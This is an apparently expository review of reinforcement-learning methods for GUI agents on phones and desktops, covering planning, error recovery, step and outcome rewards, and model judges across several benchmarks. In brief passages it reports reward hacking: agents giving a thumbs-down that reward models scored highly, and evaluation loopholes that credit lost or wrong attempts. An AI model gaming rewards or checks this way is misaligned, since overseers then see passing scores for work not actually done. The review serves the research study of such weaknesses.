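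The way the method builds its attempts is a more serious problem for planning. The paper describes the eight answers at each step as independent. If they are, the third answer at step 5 doesn't follow from the third answer at step 2. A good plan at step 2 then can't have caused the success at step 5, and any extra credit it gets for that success is due to chance.

The method still improved step accuracy on long recorded tasks. On AndroidControl tasks of at least 14 steps with high-level instructions, it reached about 66%, compared with 58% to 60% for GRPO with a sparse reward for the whole attempt. On tasks of 6 to 13 steps, it reached about 70%, compared with 66% to 67% for GRPO. The larger gain on longer tasks is consistent with better planning, but the paper doesn't measure subgoals. The finished agent completed 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks, but the paper reports no corresponding figure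 for the GRPO version.

The reward compares the agent's actions with an expert's, so it is hard to game, but it also penalises valid alternatives. The paper suggests that a learned judge could replace the expert labels, but warns that this would risk reward hacking.

### When the screen doesn't fit the plan

Hi-Agent did well in one test with an unexpected starting screen. When Wu and colleagues started it from the list of all apps instead of the home screen, its success rate fell only from 87.9% to 83.2%. The rate for DigiRL, an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 71.9% to 27.6%. But most of the tasks were searches, so Hi-Agent could keep its plan of opening Chrome first and only had to find the icon in a new place.

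To revise a plan, an agent also has to know how much of the task it has completed. Deng and colleagues showed three GUI agents pairs of screenshots from the same task and asked which came first. The agents did well on screenshots from neighbouring steps but much worse on those further apart, partly because tasks often return to the same screen. Deng and colleagues therefore give their planner a written summary of progress.

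Recorded tasks give an agent little practice at revising a plan, because the next screen always follows from the recorded action. Surprises appear only if the person recording the task encountered them. Zheng and colleagues' milestones can change, but only after an attempt succeeds by a better route. An agent that finds a meeting cancelled and sensibly looks for the next one earns no milestone credit for doing so unless the list already includes that step.

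A direct test would change the app partway through a task, for example by cancelling the meeting after the agent has opened the calendar. Researchers could then check whether the agent changes its next subgoal and whether its action matches the new one. Comparing agents trained on the same data with and without a subgoal reward would show whether the reward teaches an agent to revise its plan or only to name the next recorded step.

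## Whether agents learn to recover from their own mistakes

Suppose a phone has alarms at 6:30 and 7:30, and its owner asks an agent to move the 6:30 alarm to 7:00. The agent taps the 7:30 alarm by mistake, which opens that alarm's editor. To recover, the agent has to notice that it opened the wrong alarm, go back to the list, and tap the 6:30 alarm instead of repeating its mistake.

If the agent doesn't notice the mistake, it sets the open alarm to 7:00 and saves. The list now shows alarms at 6:30 and 7:00, so the task looks finished, but the old alarm will still ring at 6:30 and the 7:30 alarm is gone. Pressing the back button can't undo this, so the agent would have to set the changed alarm back to 7:30 and then edit the 6:30 one.

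### Noticing, undoing and choosing differently

Noticing mistakes can be partly automatic. The phone agent in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) must stop and reflect whenever it issues the same action three times in a row. It has to acknowledge that the action isn't working, suggest why, list two or three alternatives and pick the one that takes the least effort. This catches repeated taps on a button that doesn't respond, but not mistakes like the wrong alarm, where every tap does something. For those, the agent also writes down the result it expects from each action, which it can compare with the next screen.

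In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested undoing separately from the rest of a desktop task. They replayed successful attempts that gave the same result every time, stopped partway, and had a model steer the computer off course. The agent then had to restore the computer to its state before the model intervened. A screenshot can't show every leftover change, such as an altered settings file, so they also replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeded.

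Agents that simply carried on with the task seldom restored the earlier state. When a model was given a screenshot of that state, some context and the job of returning to it, the success rate rose more than tenfold. Agents can apparently undo many mistakes that they don't try to undo. But in the second setup, the model didn't have to notice the error or decide how far back to go. The test also counts an agent as failing if it repairs the task without returning to the earlier state, though that is also a good way to recover.

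Undoing a mistake helps even if the agent then has to try again unaided. Bang and colleagues let a 32-billion-parameter agent retry OSWorld tasks it had failed, starting from different points. With few retries, starting from a state partway through the failed attempt worked better than starting over, but the gap narrowed with more retries.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured this on phones in *AndroidFlux*. They restarted agents partway through recorded AndroidWorld attempts, either just before or just after the first error. Across 312 cases, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 36.9% of the tasks from just before the error and 29.5% from just after. Perfectly undoing the error would therefore have raised its completion rate by about seven percentage points. The agent failed most tasks even when restarted before the error, because it still had to get that step and all the later ones right.

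Rewinding added an average of 8.8 points across the agents when the error came in the first three steps, but only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more. Lim and colleagues also left the error in place and compared a good next action with a bad one. The good action did not help after early errors (−1.0 points) but added 5.9 points after late ones.

### What expert recordings leave out

Offline training gives an agent little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. An expert trajectory for the alarm task goes from the alarm list to the 6:30 editor, so it contains no screenshot of the 7:30 editor. If the agent taps 7:30, it scores 0 and training moves on to the next example. The agent learns to avoid the mistake but never has to act on the screen that the tap would have opened.

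UI-S1's patches don't fill this gap because they replace the agent's wrong action with the expert's. The agent therefore sees neither the 7:30 editor nor any record of its mistake.

Other ways of learning from successful runs have the same weakness. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that look up similar past situations while they work. A memory of successful runs holds no examples of recovery, so the paper adds a second memory that pairs faulty sequences with the steps that repaired them. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) states that supervised training on successful demonstrations does not explicitly suppress recurring errors. It therefore adds a stage of step-level reinforcement learning on six kinds of error, including repeating an action that has no effect.

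Human recordings contain some mistakes, but people and agents make different ones. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared failed attempts by 12 desktop agents with three training datasets. The mistakes in the training data were mostly slips that were visible at once, such as a missed click. The agents more often made planning or perception mistakes, some of which became apparent only several steps later.

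### Two practice scenarios in InfiGUI-R1

InfiGUI-R1 was an early attempt to put error states into offline reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues had the base model answer each recorded step several times, with extra randomness, and kept the steps that it got right only some of the time. They turned each of these steps into two practice scenarios, which would look like this for the alarm task:

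| | Ordinary step | Error escape | Back on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Alarm list | Editor for the 7:30 alarm | Alarm list |
| History | Open Clock, tap Alarms | Open Clock, tap Alarms, tap 7:30 | Open Clock, tap Alarms, tap 7:30, go back |
| Right answer | Tap 6:30 | Go back | Tap 6:30 |

The error-escape scenario covers noticing and undoing, and the back-on-track scenario covers choosing differently.

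InfiGUI-R1 uses its usual reward for both the error-escape and back-on-track scenarios. In the error-escape scenario, going back earns 1, while a well-formed tap on the hour dial earns 0.1 before any credit for subgoals. If one of four answers goes back and the other three tap the dial, the advantage is +0.90 for going back and −0.30 for each tap. In the back-on-track scenario, tapping 6:30 earns 1 and tapping 7:30 again earns 0.28.

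A simple matching reward can score a recovery step as easily as any other, provided that someone supplies the screen and knows the right answer. Only the screen, the history and the right answer differ from an ordinary step, so part of the trouble with offline training seems to be the missing error states. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the error screens. This is a difficulty because AndroidControl's recordings don't include the results of taps that the person recording didn't make.

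They decide in advance which escape action counts as correct, such as pressing the back button. This works when the agent is in the editor for the 7:30 alarm, but not if it has already saved the wrong alarm. If it has switched an alarm off by mistake, the agent is still on the alarm list screen, and going back would take it away from the switch it needs.

The back-on-track scenario could also teach the model a shortcut. The correct action there is never the one the agent has just backed out of, so the model could learn to always try something else after going back. That would be wrong if the agent had left a correct page by mistake.

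Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 reflection-focused trajectories alongside 10,000 ordinary ones, but they report no version trained without the reflection-focused set, so it is unknown whether those scenarios taught recovery at all. Their AndroidControl score doesn't measure recovery, because the agent is given a correct history at every step. An agent could score well there and still be unable to recover from its first wrong tap.

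### Trying again on the same screen

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents*, 2025) also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own mistakes, but didn't show it the results of those mistakes. They first gave the model supervised training on screens and reasoning, then ran it on recorded tasks and collected the steps it got wrong. A 72-billion-parameter model compared each wrong answer with the correct one and wrote up to three hints that didn't reveal the correct answer.

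In the first round of reinforcement learning, the model gets the alarm list again, along with its earlier reasoning, its tap on 7:30, a statement that this was wrong, and the hints. It has to explain the mistake, reason afresh and choose an action. The reward is

reward = format × (action + 0.2 × memory)

The action term rewards matching the recorded action and gives extra credit for clicks close to the recorded point. The memory term is 1 if a judge model finds that the reasoning uses the agent's earlier actions, and 0 otherwise. A second round mixes in grounding examples and removes the hints and the earlier mistake, which the agent won't have in normal use.

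This training teaches the model to choose a different action, but little else. The model doesn't have to notice the error, because the prompt identifies it, or undo it, because the alarm list is still on the screen. On a phone, the error would have opened the wrong editor, and the model would have to notice that without being told and then go back.

As an ablation, Wang and colleagues trained a version with ordinary GRPO, which did worse than their full method on AITW's phone tasks and Mind2Web's web tasks. This version lacked the reflection prompts, the memory reward and the mixture with grounding, so any of the three could account for the gap. In a separate run, telling the GRPO model to pay attention to its history could make it worse, which suggests that the instruction alone isn't enough.

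In unfamiliar Chinese mini-programs, the agent also got 82.8% of steps right on 103 takeaway orders of about ten steps each, and completed 24.3% of the orders without an error. The original 3-billion-parameter model got 51.2% of steps right and completed none. This large gain in navigation comes from avoiding wrong taps. An order counts as complete only if every click matches its annotation, so an agent that made a mistake and repaired it would fail.

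### Taking over after an error

Bu and colleagues tested recovery from real mistakes. To build their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, they had experts go through about 1,500 failed desktop attempts, find the action that caused each failure and sort it into one of 11 types. The experts also corrected any unrelated mistakes that came earlier. The benchmark has 1,216 cases, each of which runs as follows:

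1. The system restores the computer's starting state and replays the correct steps up to the mistake.
2. It replays the mistake and then up to five more steps of the failed attempt. The number of extra steps is the error depth.
3. The agent under test takes over, with the whole history converted to its own format, and tries to complete the task.

In the phone example, depth 0 would be the moment the editor for the 7:30 alarm opens. At depth 3, the agent would take over after the wrong alarm had been set to 7:00 and saved.

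Bu and colleagues measure the share of tasks that the agent completes after taking over. They also use a model to judge whether the agent recognises the error in its first thought. The model's judgments matched human judgments at least 96% of the time on a sample of 200 cases.

| Agent | Success, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
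| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| RoTS-7B (retrained) | 43.5% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 26.7% | 51.9% |
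| RoTS-32B (retrained) | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |

Every agent does much worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. The paper describes depth 0 inconsistently, once as the point just after the mistake and once as a correct start with no mistake, so the depth 0 results may show ordinary success rather than recovery.

Bu and colleagues call noticing an error a prerequisite for recovery, but GUI-Owl-7B noticed only 5.9% of errors and still completed 10.4% of tasks at depth 5. This may be because an agent can notice an error after its first thought, or fix it without commenting on it. Bu and colleagues also compare GPT 5.1 with and without Jedi-7B, a separate model that finds elements on the screen. They argue that recovery takes more than noticing, because Jedi-7B raised success without changing how often GPT 5.1 noticed errors. That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak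 support for it, because Jedi-7B had already more than doubled success at depth 0 and both versions lost about half of their success by depth 5.

How often agents recover depends heavily on the kind of mistake. On average, five agents succeeded 43.1% of the time after clicking the wrong element and 35.2% after clicking or dragging imprecisely. They succeeded 12.7% of the time after working on the wrong file or cells, 16.7% after misunderstanding the goal and 11.1% after failing to stop when the task was done. The last two figures come from only 23 and 13 failed attempts. Still, the mistakes that a click reward penalises most directly seem to be among the easier ones to repair.

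### Training on agents' own errors

The two RoTS agents in the table are Qwen2.5-VL models that Bu and colleagues retrained with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. RoTS, short for Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis, is their method for producing the training data. For each of 20,000 desktop tasks, an agent makes four attempts, which form a tree that branches wherever the attempts diverge. The method then extends the tree in two ways over 32 rounds.

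On a successful branch, it looks for a fragile state, where the agent often proposes a wrong action, and lets the agent continue from there in the hope of finding a new mistake. It chooses the state with the highest score:

score = (1 − share of proposals that are right) + 0.25 × √(ln(parent's visits + 1) / (own visits + 1))

A state's visits are the number of times the method has already branched from it, and its parent is the state one step earlier. If the method has never branched from either of two states but has branched three times from each one's parent, and the agent's proposals are right 40% of the time in one state and 90% in the other, the scores are 0.89 and 0.39. The method picks the state with the 40% rate first, and the second term keeps it from returning to the same state forever.

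When a branch fails, a model compares it with neighbouring branches in the tree, identifies where the attempt went wrong and writes advice. The method restores the error state, and another model continues from there with the advice. In one case, an agent had finished changing a computer's languages but then also removed English. The advice was to restore English, and the second model did so. This correction was specific to the mistake, whereas InfiGUI-R1 would have offered only its fixed escape action.

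Bu and colleagues kept the steps that their checking models judged correct, even if the attempt as a whole failed. The final set has 720,000 ordinary steps and 80,000 in which the agent's reasoning identifies an earlier mistake and how to correct it. The earlier mistakes appear only in the history, so the model learns to respond to them without learning to make them. The process cost about $48,000 and took 16 days of computing, far more than using a set of recordings.

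At depth 5, RoTS-7B completed 26.7% of tasks, compared with 1.3% for the model it started from. Most of that gain must be general skill, because the original model managed only 5.1% even at depth 0. A fairer measure of recovery is how much of its depth-0 success an agent keeps at depth 5. RoTS-7B keeps 61%, OpenCUA-7B 47% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 59%, so the advantage over the last of these is slight. RoTS-32B keeps 67% and OpenCUA-32B 57%. (The paper prints a 53% fall for OpenCUA-32B, but its own scores give 43%.)

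The ablations are better evidence. Bu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps in each run, but changed the source of the steps. One source was AgentNet, a set of human demonstrations in which people sometimes correct their own errors.

| Ordinary steps | Steps that correct a mistake (10%) | Noticed the error | Success after an error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
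| Human | Human mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human | Agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents | Agents' mistakes | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Adding human mistakes to the data raised the success rate after an error by only about one point. Replacing them with agents' mistakes in a tenth of the data raised it by eight points. To learn to recover, agents apparently have to practice on the mistakes that agents really make.

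Training on longer recoveries also helped. Success after an error was 12.1% when the data included no corrective steps, 15.5% when it included recoveries that finished the task within two steps of the error state, 20.7% with a limit of five steps, and 22.1% with no limit. The model benefits from training on the steps that follow a return to the right screen, as well as on the return itself.

Adding corrective data helped only up to a point. OSWorld success peaked at 21.4% when corrective steps made up 10% of the data. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, below the score with no corrective steps. Even the final agent sometimes tried to correct mistakes it hadn't made. When a shopping page loaded incompletely, the agent treated it as the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have finished the task from there.

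Better recovery also added little to ordinary success. Trained only on repeated attempts, the model completed 12.1% of tasks after an error and 18.1% of OSWorld tasks. Adding recoveries from failed branches raised these to 18.1% and 19.5%. Adding only the search for fragile states raised them to 14.4% and 19.6%, nearly the same OSWorld gain with a much smaller gain in recovery. The recovery data did make the agent more consistent, raising the share of OSWorld tasks it completed in all four attempts from 8.6% to 12.1%, compared with 9.1% for the search for fragile states.

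### The reward, the training states or the reasoning

Each corrective step in the RoTS data contains both an error screen and a written explanation of the mistake, so the gain could come from either. Some other comparisons separate their effects better.

Lim and colleagues compared versions of six models with and without written reasoning, starting just after an error:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
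|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.8% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 44.6% | 47.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.1% | 42.6% |

Their explanation is that reasoning helps only after reinforcement learning on GUI tasks, which they say the last two models had. This fits the pattern except for Gemma's small gain, but a comparison of six models that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The scores also measure task completion, so reasoning could have raised or lowered them through its effect on steps unrelated to the error.

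The paper's strongest example of recovery through reflection and replanning has a similar problem. Putting Gemini Flash 3.0 inside MobileRun, a framework that adds both, raised its success rate just after an error from 39.7% to 67.0%. But it raised the success rate just before the error slightly more, from 41.4% to 69.9%, so the framework made the agent better at phone tasks in general.

Bu and colleagues found that written advice modestly helped an existing model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, recover from mistakes. The model completed 42.9% of tasks from error states without help, 44.3% when it restarted from better-chosen points, and 46.1% when it also received advice about the mistake. Training on the right mistakes improved the 7-billion-parameter model much more, though that model also had far more room to improve.

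*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the effect of the training states from the effect of how training assigns credit. It studied language-model agents that call software functions and read the results as text, rather than GUI agents. Before training, Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 83.7% of its attempts. It later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, according to a judge model.

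ReflectPO looks for places where attempts at the same task diverged with different results, or where one attempt went round in a loop. A stronger model writes a hint, the system restores the state after the error, and the agent continues with the hint in view. All the agent's new actions then share one advantage:

advantage = (reward of the new attempt − reward of the original) / σ, limited to between −1 and 1

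Here σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary action advantages in the batch. If σ is 0.5 and the score rises from 0 on the original attempt to 1 on the new one, the result is 2, which the limit reduces to 1. A continuation that also fails gets 0. The training update leaves out the hint, so the agent learns to make the correction without it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on task results reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but left its recovery rates almost unchanged. ReflectPO added another 2.5 percentage points to the share of wrong steps the agent corrected, and 2.7 points to the share of faulty attempts in which it corrected every error. The agent still left roughly four in five of its errors uncorrected.

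In the ablation, ordinary reinforcement learning had an average benchmark score of 41.3%. Assigning credit according to where attempts diverged raised it to 43.2%, and adding the recovery attempts raised it to 45.4%. The credit assignment and the new training states from the recovery attempts therefore improved the overall score by about the same amount. Li and Cai don't give recovery rates for the version with only the new credit assignment, so the two changes may have contributed unequally to recovery itself. Some of the second gain may also come from the stronger model's hints.

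For GUI agents, Lim and colleagues take an approach closer to InfiGUI-R1's, using real mistakes from many agents. Their dataset for offline reinforcement learning has 8,499 situations, and in 2,080 of them the agent has just made its first error and has to choose what to do next. They report that training on it improves both recovery and success from a clean start.

Adding error screens makes the reward harder to compute, because no expert has recorded the right action for them. Lim and colleagues tested whether learned reward models could judge the actions instead. They collected 100 pairs of possible next actions, mostly from just after an error, and used each model to pick the better action in each pair. One reward model, from the earlier UI-Genie project, had ranked 91.5% of pairs correctly on that project's own test, but it ranked only 52% of these pairs correctly, which is close to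 chance. To find out which action was better, Lim and colleagues had to carry out both, let 12 agents continue from each result, and count how many finished the task.

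## Rewards for completed tasks as an alternative

An outcome reward scores a whole attempt, usually with 1 if the task is complete at the end and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an agent that has to move the 6:30 alarm to 7:00 opens the 7:30 alarm by mistake, then goes back and changes the right one. It still gets 1, the same as an agent that made no mistakes. In the dark-mode task, the route through the search icon also gets 1, although nobody listed it as a valid route.

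An outcome reward can teach recovery without anyone preparing error screens. Suppose an agent makes four attempts and opens the 7:30 alarm by mistake in all of them. In two it goes back and finishes the task, and in the other two it changes that alarm and saves it. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The wrong tap occurs in all four attempts, so the updates to its probability roughly cancel out. Going back occurs only in the successful attempts, so training makes it more likely.

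The same method can reinforce a mistake. Suppose one of four attempts opens the wrong alarm, corrects the error and succeeds, while the other three open the right alarm but forget to save. Every action in the successful attempt gets +1.73, including the wrong tap, and the three correct taps get −0.58 each. Over many attempts this should average out, because opening the wrong alarm makes success less likely. But the agent needs many attempts to learn which step mattered, and Hu and colleagues put the length of an attempt at 50 to 200 steps. Progress and milestone rewards are meant to reduce this problem by giving credit during the attempt.

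### What eight failures teach

Early in training, an agent may fail a hard task on every attempt. If all eight attempts in a group score 0, the agent learns nothing from the reward, even though it ran each attempt in full on a live computer.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
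| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

One remedy is to discard these groups and sample more, as *DAPO* does in mathematics. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works less well for GUI agents, because attempts are resource-intensive and successes are rare. It instead stores the agent's successful attempts at each task. When all eight new attempts fail, it replaces one at random with a stored success. The group then has one reward of 1 and seven of 0, which gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest attempts first, to keep the examples close to what the current model would do.

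Replay can't help with a task that the agent has never completed. Before training, Lu, Zhong and colleagues therefore had their agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, try each of OSWorld's 369 tasks 16 times, and kept the 128 tasks that it completed at least once. They then trained the agent on these tasks, using 256 virtual computers in parallel. One pass through the tasks took about 1.2 hours, compared with more than six hours on eight computers.

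The first two columns of scores in the table cover the whole benchmark, with at most 15 steps per task. The last two come from a separate experiment that trained on 32 of the 128 tasks and held out the other 96.

| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | OSWorld Hard | 32 training tasks | 96 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| GRPO | 26.0% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 52.1% |
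| ARPO | 29.9% | 23.8% | 81.3% | 56.3% |

ARPO raised the agent's OSWorld score by 6.4 points, or about 24 tasks, but the agent had practised on 128 of the tasks in the test. In a separate experiment, training barely helped with tasks the agent hadn't practised. It went from completing 14 to 26 of the 32 tasks it practised, but only from 53 to 54 of the 96 it didn't.

Failed attempts seem useful for training. When Lu, Zhong and colleagues used supervised training on successful attempts alone, the agent scored 21.8% on OSWorld, below the untrained model. GRPO, which also learns from failures, scored 26.0%. ARPO scored 27.3% in this comparison instead of 29.9%, so differences of two or three points between methods call for some caution.

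The only evidence that the agent recovers from errors is a single example. When asked to make the 2 in "H2O" a subscript, the trained agent clicks the superscript button, detects the error and presses Ctrl+Z. Success on this task rose from 25% to 62.5%, but that may be because the agent clicked the right button more often. Lu, Zhong and colleagues don't measure how often agents detect or undo their mistakes.

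### Scripts and model judges

Rewarding completed tasks requires a way to decide whether a task is complete. In AndroidWorld, a script inspects app databases, files and system settings, or compares the agent's answer with the expected one. For the alarm task, it could check that there are alarms at 7:00 and 7:30 and none at 6:30. A script that only looked for an alarm at 7:00 would also pass an agent that changed the wrong alarm to 7:00.

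Scripts are usually the most reliable option, but people have to write one for each task, and the scoring can still have loopholes. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the right response is to declare failure. Lu, Zhong and colleagues note that some earlier evaluations automatically made this declaration when an agent ran out of steps, so an agent that was lost could get credit for recognising an impossible task. OSWorld Hard removes the automatic declaration, which lowers the untrained agent's score by 5.3 points.

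A model judge reads the request, looks at screenshots from the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. This works for tasks that have no script to check the result, but the judge may overlook a detail. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to add text to the top of a note but put it below the existing content. Several earlier judges passed the attempt because the requested words were there. This was an ordinary mistake, not a trick the agent had learned in training. The behavior in *ProgRM* is closer to learned reward hacking, since some agents gave a thumbs-down and their reward models sometimes scored it highly.

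Xiong and colleagues' method, AdaptRubric, gives the judge a list of criteria:

1. A model assigns the request to one of eight categories, such as deleting something or sending a message.
2. It retrieves a prepared rubric for that category, with the checks to make and common mistakes to look for.
3. It adds up to two checks taken from the request itself, such as the text's position in the note.
4. The judge applies the rubric to at most ten screenshots and returns 1 or 0.

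AdaptRubric was tested on 1,409 attempts from phones, desktops and the web, about half of them successful. Averaged over eight judge models, it was right 86.7% of the time with ten screenshots, compared with 85.0% for ZeroGUI, an earlier method, with the same number. ZeroGUI scored 79.1% with only the last two screenshots, so giving it more screenshots improved accuracy more than replacing it with AdaptRubric did.

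These errors matter more in training, where successes can be rare. AdaptRubric's scores with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge imply that the judge passed 86% of successful attempts and 18% of failed ones. If an agent succeeded in 20 out of 100 attempts, a judge with those rates would pass about 17 of the successes and 14 of the 80 failures, so nearly half of the rewards would go to failed attempts.

### Changing only the judge

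Xiong and colleagues then trained MAI-UI-8B, an 8-billion-parameter phone agent, with four different judges and kept the rest of the training the same. They used GRPO with four attempts per task, each up to 50 steps long, and measured success on MobileWorld. The accuracy column shows each method's accuracy on the 1,409 labelled attempts with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge model.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | MobileWorld success | Tasks completed, of 117 |
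|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 78.7% | 23.08% | 27 |
| OS-Themis | 78.7% | 22.22% | 26 |
| ZeroGUI | 83.3% | 22.22% | 26 |
| AdaptRubric | 84.0% | 23.93% | 28 |

Xiong and colleagues report a gain of 4.23 points for AdaptRubric, from 19.70% to 23.93%. But the 19.70% is the score of MAI-UI-8B without an external judge, taken from another paper. Training with any of the other judges gives at least 22.22%, so most of the gain can't come from the choice of judge. When only the judge changes, AdaptRubric is ahead by one or two tasks, and the reported uncertainty in its score is about one task. The rubrics were also built partly from labelled attempts at MobileWorld tasks, which could favour AdaptRubric on this test.

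The judge's accuracy didn't predict the result of training very well. ZeroGUI was much more accurate than DigiRL on the labelled attempts, but the agent trained with it completed one fewer task than the agent trained with DigiRL. The differences are too small to establish how much a better judge helps, and the experiment doesn't measure planning or recovery separately from task success.

### Showing the judge a finished task

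A judge can also compare an attempt with a successful one. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the last screenshot of a successful attempt and has a model draw boxes around the parts that matter. The judge receives this picture along with the agent's current screen and past actions. For the alarm task, the example would show alarms at 7:00 and 7:30. If the agent had changed the wrong alarm, its list would show 6:30 and 7:00, and the judge would have a good chance of spotting the difference.

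GSAR was right on 91.5% of more than 300 AndroidWorld attempts, averaged over four judge models, compared with 68% to 78% for three earlier methods. Nearly all the improvement comes from the example screenshot. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, adding the screenshot raised accuracy from 76.8% to 90.5%, and adding the boxes raised it to 92.1%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared GSAR with scripts by training UI-TARS-7B-DPO on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and testing it on the whole benchmark. Success rose from 26.7% (31 tasks) to 30.2% (35 tasks) with GSAR and to 32.8% (38 tasks) with scripts. Scripts are the more reliable reward, but they led by only three tasks. GSAR was slightly faster because the scripts had to query the device after every action.

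Judge errors had a clearer effect with StepCritic, an earlier method that often marks failed attempts as successful. Its rewards were too high during training, and the resulting agents did worse than those trained with GSAR.

GSAR's results on a second benchmark raise the same concern as ARPO's. The benchmark has 86 tasks, half of them for training. GSAR improved the UI-TARS agent's success rate by 23.2% on the training half and by 8.1% on all the tasks. If these are percentage points, the agent completed ten more tasks in the training half but only seven more overall, so it must have completed about three fewer in the other half. The benchmark measures completion, so we can't tell from it whether the agent planned better, recovered from errors better or just remembered the training tasks.

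GSAR also limits the freedom that an outcome reward is supposed to give an agent, because it accepts any sequence of actions but only one final state. If an agent can satisfy a request in several ways that look different at the end, the judge may reject a valid one. Deletions are also difficult because the deleted item is no longer there to draw a box around.

### Live training on thousands of machines

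ByteDance combines several kinds of outcome reward in UI-TARS-2, which is much larger than the agents above, with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. It trains on several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the way it judges success depends on the task:

| Task | How it decides the reward |
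|---|---|
| Games | A script reads the score, level or remaining lives |
| Finding information on the web | A language model compares the answer with a known one |
| Other web tasks | UI-TARS-2 judges the attempt from its text history and last five screenshots |

Using the agent as its own judge avoids the need for scripts or known answers, and ByteDance gives the agent extra training as a judge. But the agent and the judge may share the same misunderstanding. If the model can't tell while acting which alarm it has changed, it may not be able to tell when it judges the result either.

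UI-TARS-2 uses Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO, with a critic that ByteDance trains in advance. A failed attempt can score below the critic's prediction even if every other attempt at the task also failed, so the method doesn't need a success in each group.

The agent scored 47.5% on OSWorld and 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%, a gain of about 13 tasks. These scores cover whole tasks and don't measure planning or recovery separately. The supervised stage before reinforcement learning could also have taught the agent to recover, because people watched its attempts and replaced bad actions as they happened. This gave the agent examples from screens its mistakes had led to.

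### Guidance for each token

Zhang, Wu and colleagues take a different approach in GUI-SD-v2 (September 2026), the agent that learns from the larger model Kimi-K3's guidance. Its first stage uses step rewards, including a check that a click lands in the target region. The second stage runs the agent on live Android tasks, but it uses the guidance instead of an outcome reward:

1. The agent answers without the guidance.
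2. The same model calculates the probability of each token in that answer again, this time with the guidance in its input.
3. Training moves the unguided probabilities towards the guided ones.

In one wrong answer, the guidance lowered the probability of the word "switch" from 0.68 to 0.43 and that of "Images" from 0.70 to 0.41. Training could therefore target the words that led to the mistake, whereas an outcome reward would have applied the same advantage to the entire attempt. The method also learns from failed attempts and needs only one attempt per task, but it depends on a stronger model being right about each step. AndroidWorld success was 67.2% when Kimi-K3 wrote the guidance and ranged from 57.8% to 63.7% when other models did.

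The full method raised success on MobileWorld from 17.9% to 25.6%, or from 21 tasks to 30. On AndroidWorld, the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 55.2% to 79.3%. The version trained with GRPO and step rewards stayed at 55.2%, so the guidance seems to have helped the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

Besides overall success, Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured success separately on the 27 AndroidWorld tasks that ask for information and on the other 89. The information tasks depend more on remembering what was on earlier screens.

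| Guidance in the second stage | Information tasks completed | Other tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 45 |
| Reasoning | 14 | 57 |
| Memory | 15 | 50 |
| Both | 16 | 62 |

Reasoning guidance helped most with the other tasks, which is some evidence of better decisions over several steps. On information tasks, the two kinds of guidance differed by only one task. The agent's memory notes are supposed to include possible errors, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the agent corrects those errors. It also doesn't compare guidance with an outcome reward, so we don't know which would help more on the same tasks.

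### Using both kinds of reward

Location rewards and outcome rewards can complement each other. Suppose an agent gets each step of the six-step alarm task right half the time, with independent errors that it can't repair. It would complete 1.6% of its attempts, and 88% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success. If training on recorded screens raised its step accuracy to 80%, it would complete 26% of attempts and only 9% of groups would contain no success, so the outcome reward would usually have a success to reinforce.

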